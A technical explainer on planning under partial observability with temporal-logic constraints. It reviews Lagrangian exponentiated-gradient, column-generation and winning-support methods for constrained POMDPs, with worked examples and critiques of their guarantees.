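A designer can set a minimum probability that the agent satisfies a formula, then maximise reward under that constraint. *Optimal control of partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) introduced a method for this using LTLf formulas, and Kalagarla and colleagues extended it to approximate solvers, extra reward constraints and teams of agents. The method replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary POMDPs, so existing software can handle most of the computation.

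### From a formula to a constraint on rewards

The problem is to

maximise R(μ) subject to P(μ) ≥ 1 − δ

where μ is a mixed policy, R(μ) is its expected total reward and P(μ) is its satisfaction probability. The designer can add a minimum for a second reward, such as the number of parcels delivered.

Kalagarla and colleagues move this problem to the product POMDP, where P(μ) becomes the expected value of a reward for ending in an accepting state. The original rewards stay unchanged. Their Theorem 1 states that the two problems are equivalent, so a best policy for one is also best for the other. The new problem is a constrained POMDP, in which the agent maximises one expected total reward while keeping others above a minimum.

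The method assumes that the expected length of a run has a finite bound that holds for every policy, and that the second reward is non-negative and bounded. Runs with a fixed number of steps meet the length condition. So do runs that end after each step with probability 1 − γ, which make the problem equivalent to the discounted one that most POMDP solvers handle. With γ = 0.99, the expected stopping time is 99 steps. A random ending limits how much late successes count, because a run lasts t steps only with probability γᵗ. It can also stop the agent before it finishes the task. A robot that needs 14 moves to cross a grid arrives before the run ends with probability at most 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.87, under any policy.

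When a run ends only at a goal, the analysis needs an extra argument, because under a bad policy the agent may never reach the goal. If every step before the goal has a negative reward bounded away from zero, such a policy has an expected total reward of minus infinity, so the designer can exclude it without lowering the best achievable expected reward.

### Why the best policy can be a coin toss

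Suppose only two deterministic policies are worth considering. A cautious one earns a reward of 1 and satisfies the task with probability 0.95. A greedy one earns 3 and satisfies it with probability 0.2. If the required probability is at least 0.8, the greedy policy is not allowed, and the cautious one is safer than necessary.

The agent does better if it picks a policy at random before the run, choosing the greedy one with probability 0.2 and the cautious one with probability 0.8. It then satisfies the task with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 and earns an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A constrained POMDP, unlike an ordinary one, may have no deterministic optimal policy.

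A designer can't find this mixture by tuning a bonus for success. With a bonus of λ, the cautious policy is worth 1 + 0.95λ and the greedy one 3 + 0.2λ, so they tie at λ = 2/0.75, or about 2.67. A solver returns the greedy policy for any smaller bonus and the cautious policy for any larger one. At the tie both are optimal, but the solver's objective doesn't determine the proportions in which to mix them.

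### Searching for the right bonus

The method searches for this bonus automatically. It uses the Lagrangian, a standard way to turn a constraint into a price:

L(μ, λ) = R(μ) + λ · (P(μ) − (1 − δ))

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 converts satisfaction probability into units of reward. If a policy misses the threshold, a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily low. If it meets the threshold, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals R(μ). Finding the policy that maximises the lowest value of L over λ is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem. Kalagarla and colleagues cap λ at B, which the designer chooses.

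For a fixed λ, the constant λ(1 − δ) doesn't affect which policy is best, so maximising L is an ordinary POMDP with a bonus of λ for finishing in an accepting state. The algorithm repeats the following steps K times, starting from λ = B/3:

1. Solve the POMDP with the current bonus. The experiments use SARSOP, a solver that concentrates on beliefs the agent is likely to reach under good policies.
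2. Simulate the resulting policy many times to estimate its satisfaction probability p.
3. Update the multiplier by the exponentiated-gradient rule, which lowers λ if p is above the threshold and raises it if p is below.

With a single constraint, the update that Kalagarla and colleagues give simplifies to

λ ← B · λe^(−ηg) / (B − λ + λe^(−ηg)), with g = p − (1 − δ)

where η is the step size. When there is a second constraint, it has its own multiplier, and the two together cannot exceed B. The algorithm returns a mixed policy that draws each of the K policies with probability 1/K.

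The two-policy example shows how this produces the right mixture. With B = 50, η = 2 and K = 100, λ starts at 16.7. The solver returns the cautious policy eight times while λ falls. At the ninth iteration λ is below 2.67, so the solver returns the greedy policy and λ jumps back up. The greedy policy misses the threshold by 0.6 and the cautious one exceeds it by 0.15, so one greedy iteration cancels four cautious ones. From then on every fifth policy is greedy. The final mixture contains 19 greedy policies and 81 cautious ones, which gives a reward of 1.38 and a satisfaction probability of 0.8075.

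A small linear program can choose new weights for the policies already found. Kalagarla and colleagues show that at most three policies then need a positive weight, or two in this example, so in practice the agent doesn't need to store a hundred.

### How strong are the guarantees?

Theorem 2 assumes that the solver and the estimates of p are exact. Let R* be the best reward that meets the constraint, R_max the best reward without it, and G the larger of 1 and the highest possible second reward. The returned mixture μ̄ then satisfies

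R(μ̄) ≥ R* − 2BG√(2 log 3 / K)

P(μ̄) ≥ 1 − δ − (R_max − R* + 2BG√(2 log 3 / K)) / B

The proof treats the search as a repeated game in which each policy is the best response to the current multiplier. The exponentiated-gradient rule is "no-regret", meaning that its multipliers do almost as well on average as the best single multiplier chosen in hindsight. Since L is linear in the mixture, averaging the policies gives a mixed policy that is close to optimal against every allowed λ.

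Only a larger B reduces the (R_max − R*)/B part of the permitted shortfall in satisfaction, but it also increases the permitted loss of reward. If B is very small, the method fails. With B = 2 in the two-policy example, the multiplier never reaches 2.67, so every iteration returns the greedy policy.

Theorem 3 covers approximate solvers and estimates. If each policy is within ε_bp of the best value of L, and each constraint estimate is within ε_est/(2B) of the truth, both bounds add ε_bp + 2ε_est to the square-root term. SARSOP reports a bound on its own error, which can serve as ε_bp. The estimation error is harder to control. With 200 simulated runs and a true probability of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.028. For B = 10, an error of that size raises the permitted loss by about 1.1, and simulation can't rule out a larger error.

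The guarantees are very weak at the settings used in the experiments. With B = 50, K = 100 and G = 1, Theorem 2 allows a reward loss of about 14.8 in a world where the achieved rewards are near 1.3. It also allows satisfaction to fall short by at least 0.3. Reducing the permitted reward loss to 0.1 would require about 2.2 million iterations. Kalagarla and colleagues don't state the unit of their reported runtimes, but if it is seconds, this would take about seven months on one of their smallest worlds.

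The actual results are far better than the bound, which must hold for any sequence of policies, because real runs tend to settle into a cycle like the one above. Under the update rule, the logarithm of λ/(B − λ) falls by exactly ηg at each iteration, so the average surplus over the threshold is the total fall divided by ηK. In the two-policy example, the logarithm falls by 1.5 and ηK is 200, which gives the surplus of 0.0075. As long as λ stays within a limited range, the error in satisfaction shrinks in proportion to 1/K, much faster than the 1/√K in the theorem.

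The experiments also use much larger steps than the theorem prescribes. For B = 50 and K = 100, the theorem's formula η = √(log 3 / (2KB²G²)) gives about 0.0015, but the experiments use 2, 1,350 times as large. Kalagarla and colleagues say that "slightly larger" steps can speed up convergence. With a step of 0.0015, the algorithm would need almost 10,000 iterations before it first tried the greedy policy in the two-policy example.

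A missing factor of B in the formula seems to explain part of the difference. The general result behind the theorem applies to weights that add up to 1. Rescaling them to add up to B multiplies the exponent in the update by B, but the published rule omits this factor. For example, suppose a safe policy has reward 0 and success 1, a reckless one has reward 10 and success 0, and the required probability is 0.5. The best mixture has reward 5. With B = 50 and K = 2,500, the theorem guarantees a reward of at least 2.03. But with the published step size, λ falls only from 16.7 to 12.8, which is still above 10, the value at which the two policies tie, so the algorithm returns the safe policy every time and gets no reward. Multiplying the step by B restores the guarantee. For K = 100, the correct step is about 0.074, so the value used in most of the experiments is still 27 times too large for the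 theorem to apply.

### What happened in the grid worlds

Kalagarla and colleagues tested the method on five small grid worlds. They computed the highest achievable satisfaction probability in each and set the threshold to about 90 per cent of it, so every test had a feasible solution with some margin.

| World | Task | Required | Achieved | Reward | B | K | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | eventually a, and always ¬b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 8 | 50 | 2 |
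| 2 | eventually (a or b), and always (b → (¬d until c)) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | as in world 1, with b in one of two places | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.73 | 20 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 4 | a before b or b before a, depending on a hidden fact | 0.90 | 0.87 | −14 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | two agents: ordered visits without collisions | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.59 | 50 | 50 | 2 |

In worlds 1 and 2, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise steps in a random direction other than backwards. Its position reading is equally likely to be its true cell or any neighbouring one. In the other worlds, movement is deterministic.

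World 1 has 64 cells. One high reward is on an unsafe cell and another is close to one, while the target *a* has a lower reward. In some runs, the robot goes to *a* and stays there. In others, it goes to the high-reward cell near the hazard and tries to stay. These runs are risky because the robot can slip onto an unsafe cell, and they fail the task if the robot never visits *a*.

In world 2, the robot usually goes to *a* and stays there. Occasionally it goes to *b* instead and stays there for a higher reward, which breaks the rule that it must visit *c* after *b*. Kalagarla and colleagues repeated this experiment with different thresholds and values of B. The table gives the achieved satisfaction probability, with the reward in brackets.

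| Required | B = 5 | B = 50 | B = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 (1.33) | 0.51 (1.31) | 0.52 (1.31) |
| 0.7 | 0.69 (1.14) | 0.71 (1.12) | 0.72 (1.11) |
| 0.9 | 0.89 (0.95) | 0.90 (0.94) | 0.92 (0.92) |

Reward falls by about 0.095 for each extra 0.1 of satisfaction probability. This trade-off rate is nearly constant, as one would expect if the algorithm were mixing the same two kinds of policy in different proportions. Satisfaction also rises with B, which Kalagarla and colleagues link to their bounds. A simpler explanation is that λ starts at B/3, so with a larger B the algorithm spends more iterations on cautious policies before λ falls to the trade-off rate. If that rate is 0.95, the logarithm rule predicts that satisfaction probability differs by 0.024 between B = 5 and B = 500, compared with a reported difference of 0.03.

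World 3 has the largest shortfall, 0.04, and its step size is a hundred times smaller than in the other worlds. With ηK = 2, even a slight rise in the multiplier over the whole search can leave a shortfall of that size, so more iterations or a larger step would probably have eliminated it.

The behaviour in world 3 also best shows what planning with beliefs adds. An obstacle is in either the bottom-left or the top-right corner, and both corners offer a reward, with the larger one at the top right. The robot can receive the reading "close" only when it is next to the obstacle, and does so with probability 0.9 at the bottom left but only 0.1 at the top right. If the two places are equally likely at first, a "far" reading next to the bottom-left corner lowers the probability of an obstacle there to 0.09, while the same reading at the top right would lower that corner's probability only to 0.47.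 The robot usually travels to *a* past the bottom-left corner, without entering it, and then goes to whichever corner it believes is free.

In world 4, a hidden fact determines whether the robot has to visit *a* or *b* first, and only one cell reveals it. If the two orders are equally likely, guessing would be right half the time, so the robot must detour to that cell to meet a threshold of 0.9. In the experiment, it goes there first and then visits *a* and *b* in the correct order. Nobody programmed either detour or added a separate reward for information.

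### When the average hides a bad draw

The satisfaction guarantee holds on average over the random draw of a policy. In the two-policy example, one run in five uses a policy that fails four times out of five, and these runs account for 80 per cent of all failures. The plot for world 3 shows the same pattern. The multiplier gradually falls while the policies meet the constraint, then rises again when the solver returns one that breaks it for a much higher reward. Kalagarla and colleagues report rare runs in which the agent "completely ignores the constraint". The method is meant to work this way, since every policy the solver returns goes into the final mixture with equal weight.

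Whether this is acceptable depends on who bears the risk. A courier firm that runs a robot thousands of times and pays for its own failed deliveries can reasonably care about the average. The average is harder to justify to a worker whose aisle the robot crosses after a bad draw, because the worker takes the risk for extra reward that goes to the firm. Such failures are also more predictable than those caused by an unlucky sensor reading, since anyone who looked at the draw would know before the robot moved that it would probably fail.

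Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) raise a similar objection to standard learning guarantees in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. These guarantees let extra caution in one episode cancel out a violation in another, which they don't consider safe in practice. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) proved that a Lagrangian method can learn without such cancellations, but only for agents that see the full state.

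A stricter threshold makes the agent draw a bad policy less often, but that policy is just as likely to fail the task when drawn. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent in the two-policy example draws the greedy policy in one run out of 15 and earns an average reward of 1.13. It stops drawing the greedy policy only at 0.95, where the reward falls to 1.

The designer could instead use a single deterministic policy. The algorithm has already estimated the satisfaction probability of each policy it found, so the designer can easily pick the best one that meets the threshold. In the example this is the cautious policy, which again earns 0.4 less reward. However, according to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), finding the best deterministic policy under a constraint is NP-hard in general, even when the agent sees the full state, although a polynomial-time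 algorithm can get close to the optimum for a broad class of constraints.

A deterministic policy does not guarantee sensible behaviour in every run either, because noisy observations can act like a coin toss. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that can take either of two tunnels, with a limit of 5 on expected wheel damage. In a simplified version, the rover approaches tunnel A and learns whether it is probably rocky. The expected damage from continuing through A is 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that always continues has an expected damage of exactly 5. This deterministic policy is optimal, with a reward of 12. But in half of all runs, the rover enters tunnel A expecting damage above the limit, even though the other tunnel has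 lower expected damage. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

The remedy is to apply the limit after every possible history, so that the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost always stays within it. If any policy can meet this condition, a deterministic one is optimal. Under this condition, the best reward in the simplified rover problem falls from 12 to 10. At the junction with the spill, if the robot's risk counts as a cost when it enters a corridor, the robot may not enter on a belief below 0.9. It then needs about 2.4 readings on average, compared with 1.63 for the coin-tossing robot that meets the 0.9 threshold only overall.

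Ho and colleagues compared their planner, ARCS, with earlier methods on six problems. ARCS never broke the recursive limit, while policies from the exponentiated-gradient method broke it in 30 to 100 per cent of runs. In a larger version of the tunnel problem, ARCS earned less reward than exponentiated gradient (1.03 against 1.35). It also scales less well than ordinary POMDP solvers and may never terminate on some problems.

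A designer could go further and require the agent to stay within its cost budget at every moment of every run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, with two or more such budgets, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard, again with full observation. A partially observed agent, such as the junction robot, may have no such policy.

### Teams that share only part of what they know

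In Kalagarla and colleagues' team version, the agents have a common reward. Each agent sees a shared state, all past actions, and a local state that no other agent can see.

The common-information approach turns such a team into a single decision-maker. An imaginary coordinator knows only the information that all the agents share. At each step, it gives every agent a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. Since the coordinator doesn't see the local states, it faces a POMDP, and the algorithm can search for λ as before. This is difficult because there can be so many possible rules. An agent with ten possible private states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million.

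The size of the problem depends partly on how the designer writes the task. If the formula is a conjunction of one shared requirement and one for each agent, each agent can track its own requirement with its own automaton. Kalagarla and colleagues show that an agent then needs to remember only the common history and its current local and automaton states. A single automaton for the whole formula would not allow this simplification. A mixed policy also requires the agents to make the same random draw, which they can do by using a random-number generator with a common seed.

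World 5 has two agents in a 5 × 15 grid of lanes, some of them one-way. One agent must visit two places in an order that only it knows, and one of the two orders takes it through the other agent's goal. The agents avoided collisions and reached 0.72, above the required 0.70. The run took about 53,000 time units, compared with 828 for world 2.

### Other ways to solve constrained POMDPs

The product turns the formula into an ordinary constraint, so any solver for constrained POMDPs can in principle replace the exponentiated-gradient method. One older approach is to write a linear program over a selected set of reachable beliefs. Kalagarla and colleagues object that this set keeps growing until the linear program is too large to solve. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022) also lists point-based dynamic programming and search over finite-state controllers.

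Column generation is the closest alternative. It also solves a series of POMDPs with different bonuses, but a linear program chooses both the best mixture of the policies found so far and the next bonus. In the two-policy example, once both policies have been found, the program immediately gives the 80–20 mixture and the bonus of 2.67. *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2018) converts each approximate solution into a policy graph, which can be evaluated efficiently without simulation. Kalagarla and colleagues note that column generation has been proved only to converge, whereas their own analysis relates the error to the number of iterations.

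This theoretical advantage didn't carry over to the benchmarks of Ho and colleagues, who allowed each method five minutes per problem. Column generation earned more than exponentiated gradient on five of the six problems. Exponentiated gradient exceeded the limit on expected cost by 7 per cent on the sixth problem, and by 15 and 31 per cent on two others, while column generation never exceeded it by more than 4 per cent. These tests used cost constraints, but a satisfaction constraint has the same form once the designer has built the product. Given how loose the bounds of Theorem 2 are, column generation looks like the better default.

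Larger problems call for planning during the run. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) simulates possible futures from the current belief and adjusts a multiplier as the search tree grows. The method needs only a simulator, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite search. Using a single multiplier for the whole tree can also misdirect the search, because the agent may need a different degree of caution after a bad reading than after a good one. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) therefore gives each history in the tree its own multiplier.

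*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) replaces the expected cost of each step with its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that a corridor is clear, and driving through the spill costs 1, the expected cost of entering is 0.05, but the average over the worst tenth of cases is 0.5. An existing planner can use CVaR by changing only its cost calculation. CVaR discourages risky steps but doesn't set a minimum probability of completing the task.

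Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, drop the assumption that the planner knows the model. Their agent learns from its own runs and remembers only the last l actions and l + 1 observations. They prove bounds on both lost reward and constraint violation. In these bounds, the error from forgetting is at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ)², where κ measures how quickly old information stops mattering. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 requires l = 18. For the five observations and four actions in their test world, this gives about 10²⁴ possible windows of actions and observations. The guarantees hold only on average over all the policies tried during learning, so they don't cover any single policy, including the last.

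Their assumption about forgetting is a particular problem for temporal-logic tasks. It requires any two beliefs to move closer together whenever the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation. In a product POMDP, whether the robot touched the spill a hundred steps ago still determines whether the automaton is in *failed*. If later observations carry no information about this, two beliefs that disagree about it stay equally far apart, and the assumption fails.

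## How can an agent plan for a task that never ends?

A patrol robot has to visit room A repeatedly, and a delivery robot has to reach bay C and stay there. In LTL, these tasks are "always eventually A" and "eventually always C". A planner for finite tasks can reward the agent once, when the run stops in an accepting state, but these runs never stop. No finite number of steps settles whether either robot has succeeded, because the patrol robot might never return to A and the delivery robot might still leave C. Interpreting the formula over finite runs, as LTLf does, changes the task. A robot that has to patrol both A and B would then need to be in both rooms at the last step.

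Rewarding every visit doesn't work either. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares a reliable policy with an erratic one. The reliable policy makes one good visit every ten steps, so it satisfies the task with probability 1 and averages 0.1 visits per step. The erratic policy makes a good visit at every step in half of its runs and none in the other half, so it averages 0.5. A planner that maximises average visits would choose the erratic policy, although it fails half the time.

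### Accepting end components

When an agent sees the full state, the standard solution is to find the parts of the model where it can succeed forever, then plan how to reach them. An end component is a set of states, with some allowed actions in each, where the agent can get from any state to any other and cannot leave if it takes only allowed actions. For a patrol robot that can fall down a stairwell, the upstairs rooms form an end component if the robot can move between all of them without risking a fall.

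An agent that keeps trying all the allowed actions in an end component visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever form an end component with probability 1. Under a Büchi condition, an end component of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting state. The maximum probability of satisfying the task therefore equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component, which turns the endless task into a reachability problem.

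Bouton and colleagues extended this method to POMDPs in 2020. They build the product of the POMDP and a deterministic Rabin automaton, then compute its maximal end components (those not contained in a larger one), ignoring the observations for this step. A state is a "success state" if its component meets the Rabin condition. Reaching a success state gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and a POMDP solver then maximises the expected reward. Their theorem states that this maximum equals the highest probability of satisfying the task.

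Checking only maximal end components is too strict for some Rabin conditions. If a robot can walk around a whole building and also park in bay C, the building is one large end component that contains states outside C. Under the literal definition, no state then counts as a success state for "eventually always C", even though the robot could park in C and stay there. The usual remedy is to remove the states that the robot must eventually avoid and then look for end components among the rest.

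### Point-based planning and its record

Bouton and colleagues solve the resulting problem with SARSOP, which Kalagarla and colleagues later used for finite tasks. SARSOP is a point-based value iteration method, which means it computes good plans for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. Each plan has an alpha vector, which lists its expected reward from every possible state. The plan's value at a belief is the average of these rewards, weighted by the probability the belief gives each state. The agent follows the plan with the highest value, which is a lower bound on the best achievable value. SARSOP also computes an upper bound and stops when the two are close enough. Bouton and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 so that a late success counts as much as an early one.

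On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, the solver took 207 seconds to find a policy that visits A and B in either order while avoiding C with probability at least 0.904. The results of 10,000 simulated runs were consistent with this bound. In the rock-sample problem, a rover has to bring a good rock to an exit without picking up a bad one, and it can check rocks with a sensor that gets less accurate with distance. With eight rocks and 12,545 states, the solver reached 0.979 in 87 seconds. A drone problem with only 2,402 states was harder, because the drone had to track a ground agent that could be anywhere outside its 3 × 3 field of view. The solver ran out of memory after three and a half hours with its bounds still 0.019 apart.

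No algorithm can approximate reachability probabilities in every POMDP, so Bouton and colleagues' claim that the solver can reach any precision given unlimited time can't hold in general. Without discounting, the upper bound can get stuck at 1 if some action changes nothing, because updating the bound using that action gives 1 again. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) identifies a class of models in which an algorithm can reach any precision. In these models, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The junction robot's world belongs to this class because the spill stays in place and the robot's moves always succeed.

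### When winning states need different actions

Zhou and colleagues found a more basic problem with the 2020 theorem. An accepting end component guarantees success for an agent that can choose its actions based on the state. But an agent that can't tell two states apart has to take the same action in both, even if each requires a different one.

Their Example 1 has two actions, *a* and *c*, and the agent must visit s₂ or s₃ infinitely often. It starts in s₁ and knows this. There are two accepting end components:

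- {s₀, s₃}, where an agent that sees the state wins by alternating *a* and *c*;
- {s₂, s₅}, where the agent wins by playing *a* every time.

The agent can't tell s₂ from s₅, or s₀ from s₃. Confusing s₂ with s₅ is harmless, because *a* is right in both states. But in s₀ the agent needs *c*, and playing *c* in s₃ sends it to s₄, which it can never leave. If the agent isn't sure whether it is in s₀ or s₃, no policy wins with probability 1.

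Bouton and colleagues' reward gives all four states the full value of 1, so both actions look equally good from s₁, although only *c* is optimal. Their model ends the run as soon as the hidden state enters an accepting end component, so the solver never has to determine whether the agent could continue from there.

If the planner has included every accepting end component, the computed value is still a valid upper bound on the probability of satisfying the formula. This is because an observation-based policy is also a policy in the fully observed model, and its satisfying runs almost surely end up in accepting end components. But SARSOP's lower bound applies only to the probability of reaching a success state, not to that of satisfying the formula.

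This doesn't invalidate the figures Bouton and colleagues reported. Most of their tasks end at a target, after which no decision matters. The others require the agent only to avoid something forever. Where this is possible, the agent can do it by standing still whatever the hidden state, as the rover can in rock sample. None of their tests required the agent to patrol, or to reach a place and stay there.

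### Rewards that one policy can guarantee

Zhou and colleagues replace accepting end components with winning supports. A set Θ of product states is a winning support if a single policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 from every state in Θ. The policy starts with Θ as its belief support, updates the support after each observation, and chooses its actions based on the current support. Tracking supports can take exponentially many memory states, but *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proved that almost-sure Büchi policies sometimes need that many.

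A belief can include several winning supports that call for different policies. In another of their examples, the agent could be in s₃, s₄, s₅ or s₆. Playing *a* wins from s₃ and s₄, while s₆ requires *c* and s₅ is in no winning support. Suppose the belief assigns these states probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.4. Adding up all the states from which some policy wins would give 0.95, but the agent can follow only one policy. The reward is therefore the largest probability that the belief assigns to a single winning support:

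R(b) = max over winning supports Θ of b(Θ)

Here it is 0.55, from {s₃, s₄}. The reward is 1 if the whole belief support is winning, and 0 if it contains no winning support.

This reward is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Suppose the agent follows the policy for {s₃, s₄} as if it knew that it was in one of those states. It is right with probability 0.55, and in that case it satisfies the formula with probability 1. If it is wrong, it might still succeed, so its satisfaction probability is at least 0.55. The agent may also act for a while before it commits to a winning support, in which case its satisfaction probability is at least its expected reward when it commits.

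The bound can be very loose. The agent from the earlier section that observes nothing, and must wait until it is ready before it commits, can score forever with probability arbitrarily close to 1. But every commitment carries some risk, so the agent has no winning support and its certified probability is 0. Zhou and colleagues attribute such gaps to probability lost as the agent takes repeated risks, which no almost-sure policy can recover. The gap disappears when the product is strongly revealing, because Asadi and colleagues proved that the endless task then reduces to reaching a known winning state, which is a winning support.

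The number of supports is exponential in the number of product states, so listing every winning support would take too long. Zhou and colleagues consider only supports that overlap with an accepting end component of the fully observed product, then look for end components in the belief-support MDP restricted to these supports. If one support in a component consists entirely of accepting states, every support in the component is winning. Otherwise, their algorithm pairs each support with each state the agent might be in and checks whether the agent wins from every such pair.

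### Searching for a good moment to commit

To choose actions during the run, Zhou and colleagues modify POMCP, a Monte Carlo planner that needs only a simulator of the model. Before each real action, POMCP samples possible current states, called particles, and simulates what could happen next. It stores the results in a tree whose nodes are histories h. Within the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

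V(h, a) + c · √(log N(h) / N(h, a))

where V(h, a) is the average reward after action a so far, N(h) and N(h, a) count how often the search has visited the history and tried the action, and c sets the amount of exploration. The square root favours actions that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the tree, it continues with a simple rule such as random actions.

POMCP rewards individual particles, but the new reward depends on the whole belief. The modified planner therefore stores the exact belief support at each node, which it can compute from the history without the probabilities. It also adds an action for each winning support Θ inside the current belief support. This action stops exploration and follows the policy for Θ. If a simulation picks it, the particle gets a reward of 1 if it lies in Θ and 0 otherwise, so the average reward over many particles approaches the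 probability of Θ. The simulation also stops with a reward of 1 when the whole support is winning.

The planner can then compare committing now with gathering more evidence. In one example, the belief assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the only winning support is {s₁}. Committing now guarantees a success probability of 0.1. After one more action, the belief becomes 0.08, 0.73 and 0.19, so committing then guarantees 0.73.

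A point-based solver could use the same reward. For each winning support Θ, "commit to Θ" can be an ordinary action that ends the run and gives a reward of 1 if the hidden state is in Θ. Its alpha vector is 1 for states in Θ and 0 elsewhere. SARSOP's lower bound would then be a certified lower bound on the probability of satisfying the task, which the 2020 method lacked. The solver would need only the winning supports that are not contained in larger ones, since a policy that wins from every state in a set also wins from every state in any subset.

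### A small test and larger ones

Zhou and colleagues first tested their planner on a small POMDP where the agent must visit s₃ or s₈ infinitely often and never enter s₂ or s₇. The only winning support is {s₈}. The planner's policy takes five actions, passing through s₃, and reaches a belief of 0.8 on s₈ and 0.2 on s₇. It then commits to {s₈}, which guarantees a satisfaction probability of at least 0.8. Bouton and colleagues' method reports a probability of 1 and stops planning once it reaches s₃. Its stored plans never include the action "left", which the agent needs later on the way to s₈. When Zhou and colleagues ran this policy, it never satisfied the formula. A controller with a single memory state also scored zero.

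The next experiments used larger problems, including grids of up to 120 × 120 cells where each move fails with probability 0.2. The table gives the satisfaction probabilities for three grid tasks.

| Task, while always avoiding traps | 10 × 10 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 120 × 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal 1 | 0.689 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.000 |
| Visit goal 1 infinitely often | 0.726 | 0.530 | 0.308 | 0.058 |
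| Reach goal 1 after any visit to goal 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the top row, the product of the largest grid has 43,200 states. The algorithm took 191 seconds to construct the reward and 183 seconds to plan, on a single processor thread. Zhou and colleagues present this as evidence that the method scales, but the evidence covers only running time, since the planner found no success.

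The table also shows that this zero comes from the search, not the task. Any run that visits goal 1 infinitely often also reaches it once, so the highest achievable probability in the top row must be at least as high as in the middle row. On the 50 × 50 grid, the policy for the harder task would therefore satisfy the easier one with probability at least 0.530, compared with the 0.334 that the planner found. Zhou and colleagues attribute this anomaly to the easier task's larger automaton, which has three states instead of two and so requires more simulations. The limit of 250 steps per simulation on the largest grid probably contributed too, because random moves rarely reach a distant goal within that limit, so almost every simulation returns zero and gives the search little to learn from.

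The task in the bottom row is easy because a robot that never visits goal 2 satisfies the response requirement automatically. The planner needed only about a quarter of a second for it on every grid, which suggests that the initial belief was already winning.

Results were mixed for tasks that require reaching a place and staying there. In the Hallway problem, where a robot is unsure of its position and orientation in an office building, the planner reached a success probability of 0.707 in the smaller building and 0.464 in the larger one. In a rock-sample problem where the robot has to find a good rock and stay with it, the probability fell from 0.469 on a 4 × 4 grid to 0.003 on a 7 × 7 grid. The time to construct the reward rose only from 0.08 to 0.21 seconds, so the search was again the weak part.

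Zhou and colleagues report 0.453 after about two minutes for bringing a good rock to the exit on a 4 × 4 grid with two rocks. In 2020, SARSOP reached 0.744 in 0.4 seconds on a similar problem. The rovers had different sensors, so the comparison isn't fair, but the gap is a good reason to try the certified reward with a point-based solver.

### Automata that guess

Zhou and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton in their product. It has an initial part without accepting states and a fully deterministic final part, and at some point it jumps from the first to the second. For "eventually always C", it can jump at any time, and the jump is a guess that the robot will stay in bay C from then on. If the guess is wrong, the automaton rejects the run. With these jumps, a Büchi condition can express every LTL formula.

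In the product, each jump becomes an extra action for the agent. The automaton accepts only runs that satisfy the formula, so the acceptance probability can't exceed the satisfaction probability. But it can be lower if the agent doesn't know when or where to jump. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an automaton that has to predict each letter of a random sequence. Every sequence has a correct series of predictions, but the probability of making it is 0.

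Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every fully observed MDP, the highest probability of acceptance equals the highest probability of satisfying the task. The usual constructions of limit-deterministic automata have this property. In one of their examples, the task is to see *a* infinitely often or *b* infinitely often, and the automaton has to commit to one of the letters. The agent can avoid a bad guess by waiting until it is in an end component and then choosing a letter that keeps recurring there.

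This requires the agent to know which end component it is in. In Appendix B of their paper, Zhou and colleagues define each jump as an action that specifies the next automaton state. The policy chooses jumps from the belief, as it does movements, so the guess can depend only on what the agent has observed.

For example, suppose a hidden fair coin toss sends the world into one of two states, with p true forever in one and q true forever in the other. The agent can't tell the states apart or influence anything. Every run satisfies "eventually always p, or eventually always q". But if a limit-deterministic automaton checks only one half of the formula after the jump, the agent has to choose between p and q. Waiting tells it nothing about the coin, so the best acceptance probability is 0.5, even though the satisfaction probability is 1.

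Zhou and colleagues state that the best satisfaction probability in the original POMDP equals the best acceptance probability in the product. The coin toss shows that this equality fails for some limit-deterministic automata, including ones that are good for MDPs. Their lower bounds remain valid, because a run that the automaton accepts always satisfies the formula. In the coin example, the planner would certify a lower bound of 0.5, although the best satisfaction probability is higher. None of the formulas in their experiments requires the agent to choose between alternatives like this.

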